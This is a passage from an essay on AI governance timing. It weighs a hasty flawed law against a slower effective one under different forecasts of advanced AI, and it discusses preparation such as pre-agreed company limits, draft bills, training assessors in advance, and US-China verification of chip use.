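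Whether haste is worth it again depends on the forecast. A flawed law might take six months and a fully effective one 24. On the short forecast, the flawed law does more good if it is more than about 38 per cent as effective as the better one (28 ÷ 73). With even odds ten years away, it has to be about 90 per cent as effective (87 ÷ 97). A legislature could pass the quick law and improve it later, but Congress often struggles to return to a subject once the alarm is over.

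Some people would rather delay a pause until the public understands the stakes. The headline quotation of Patel's episode with Erdil and Kokotajlo was "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause without public support might collapse the first time a rival released something better, and companies could then race ahead with the ideas and chips they had stored up. Lifland and colleagues still want an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement, and their forecast leaves no time to wait for a majority to understand.

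### What preparation could shorten

Preparation is most valuable if the short forecasts are right, and has fairly small downsides if they are wrong. Cutting a 24-month lag to 18 months raises the chance of being in time from 28 to 38 per cent on the short forecast, and from 87 to 90 per cent on the long one.

Companies and governments could agree sooner if they decided beforehand what would make them stop. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki for each company to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. After an incident, people would then argue about a measurement rather than about whether to worry. Kaplan points out that loss is an imperfect gauge. It describes a model before reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would miss abilities the company adds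 afterwards.

Having a draft ready shortens the time it takes to enact a law, and several drafts exist. The AI Futures Project published a long-term plan called *AI 2040* in July 2026 and proposals for American regulation in August, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. These drafts lack the support of 60 senators. Sponsors could use the quiet weeks to find out which provisions would lose them Republican support, and to replace the 10²⁶ threshold with one that officials can lower.

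Putting a law into force takes less time if preparation starts before it passes. The Commerce Department could draft rules and begin training assessors in 2027 whatever Congress does, and companies could invite assessors in voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace came from a report made inside the company, so outsiders already have some experience of working there.

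Verification is the hardest part to improvise, especially abroad. The nuclear test ban could leave out underground explosions and still reduce fallout, but a ban on superintelligence that left out undetectable training runs would be nearly useless. American and Chinese engineers could start now, without a treaty, on ways to show how a data centre is using its chips without revealing what else is on them. If their governments ever want a treaty, it will take much less time if a working method already exists.
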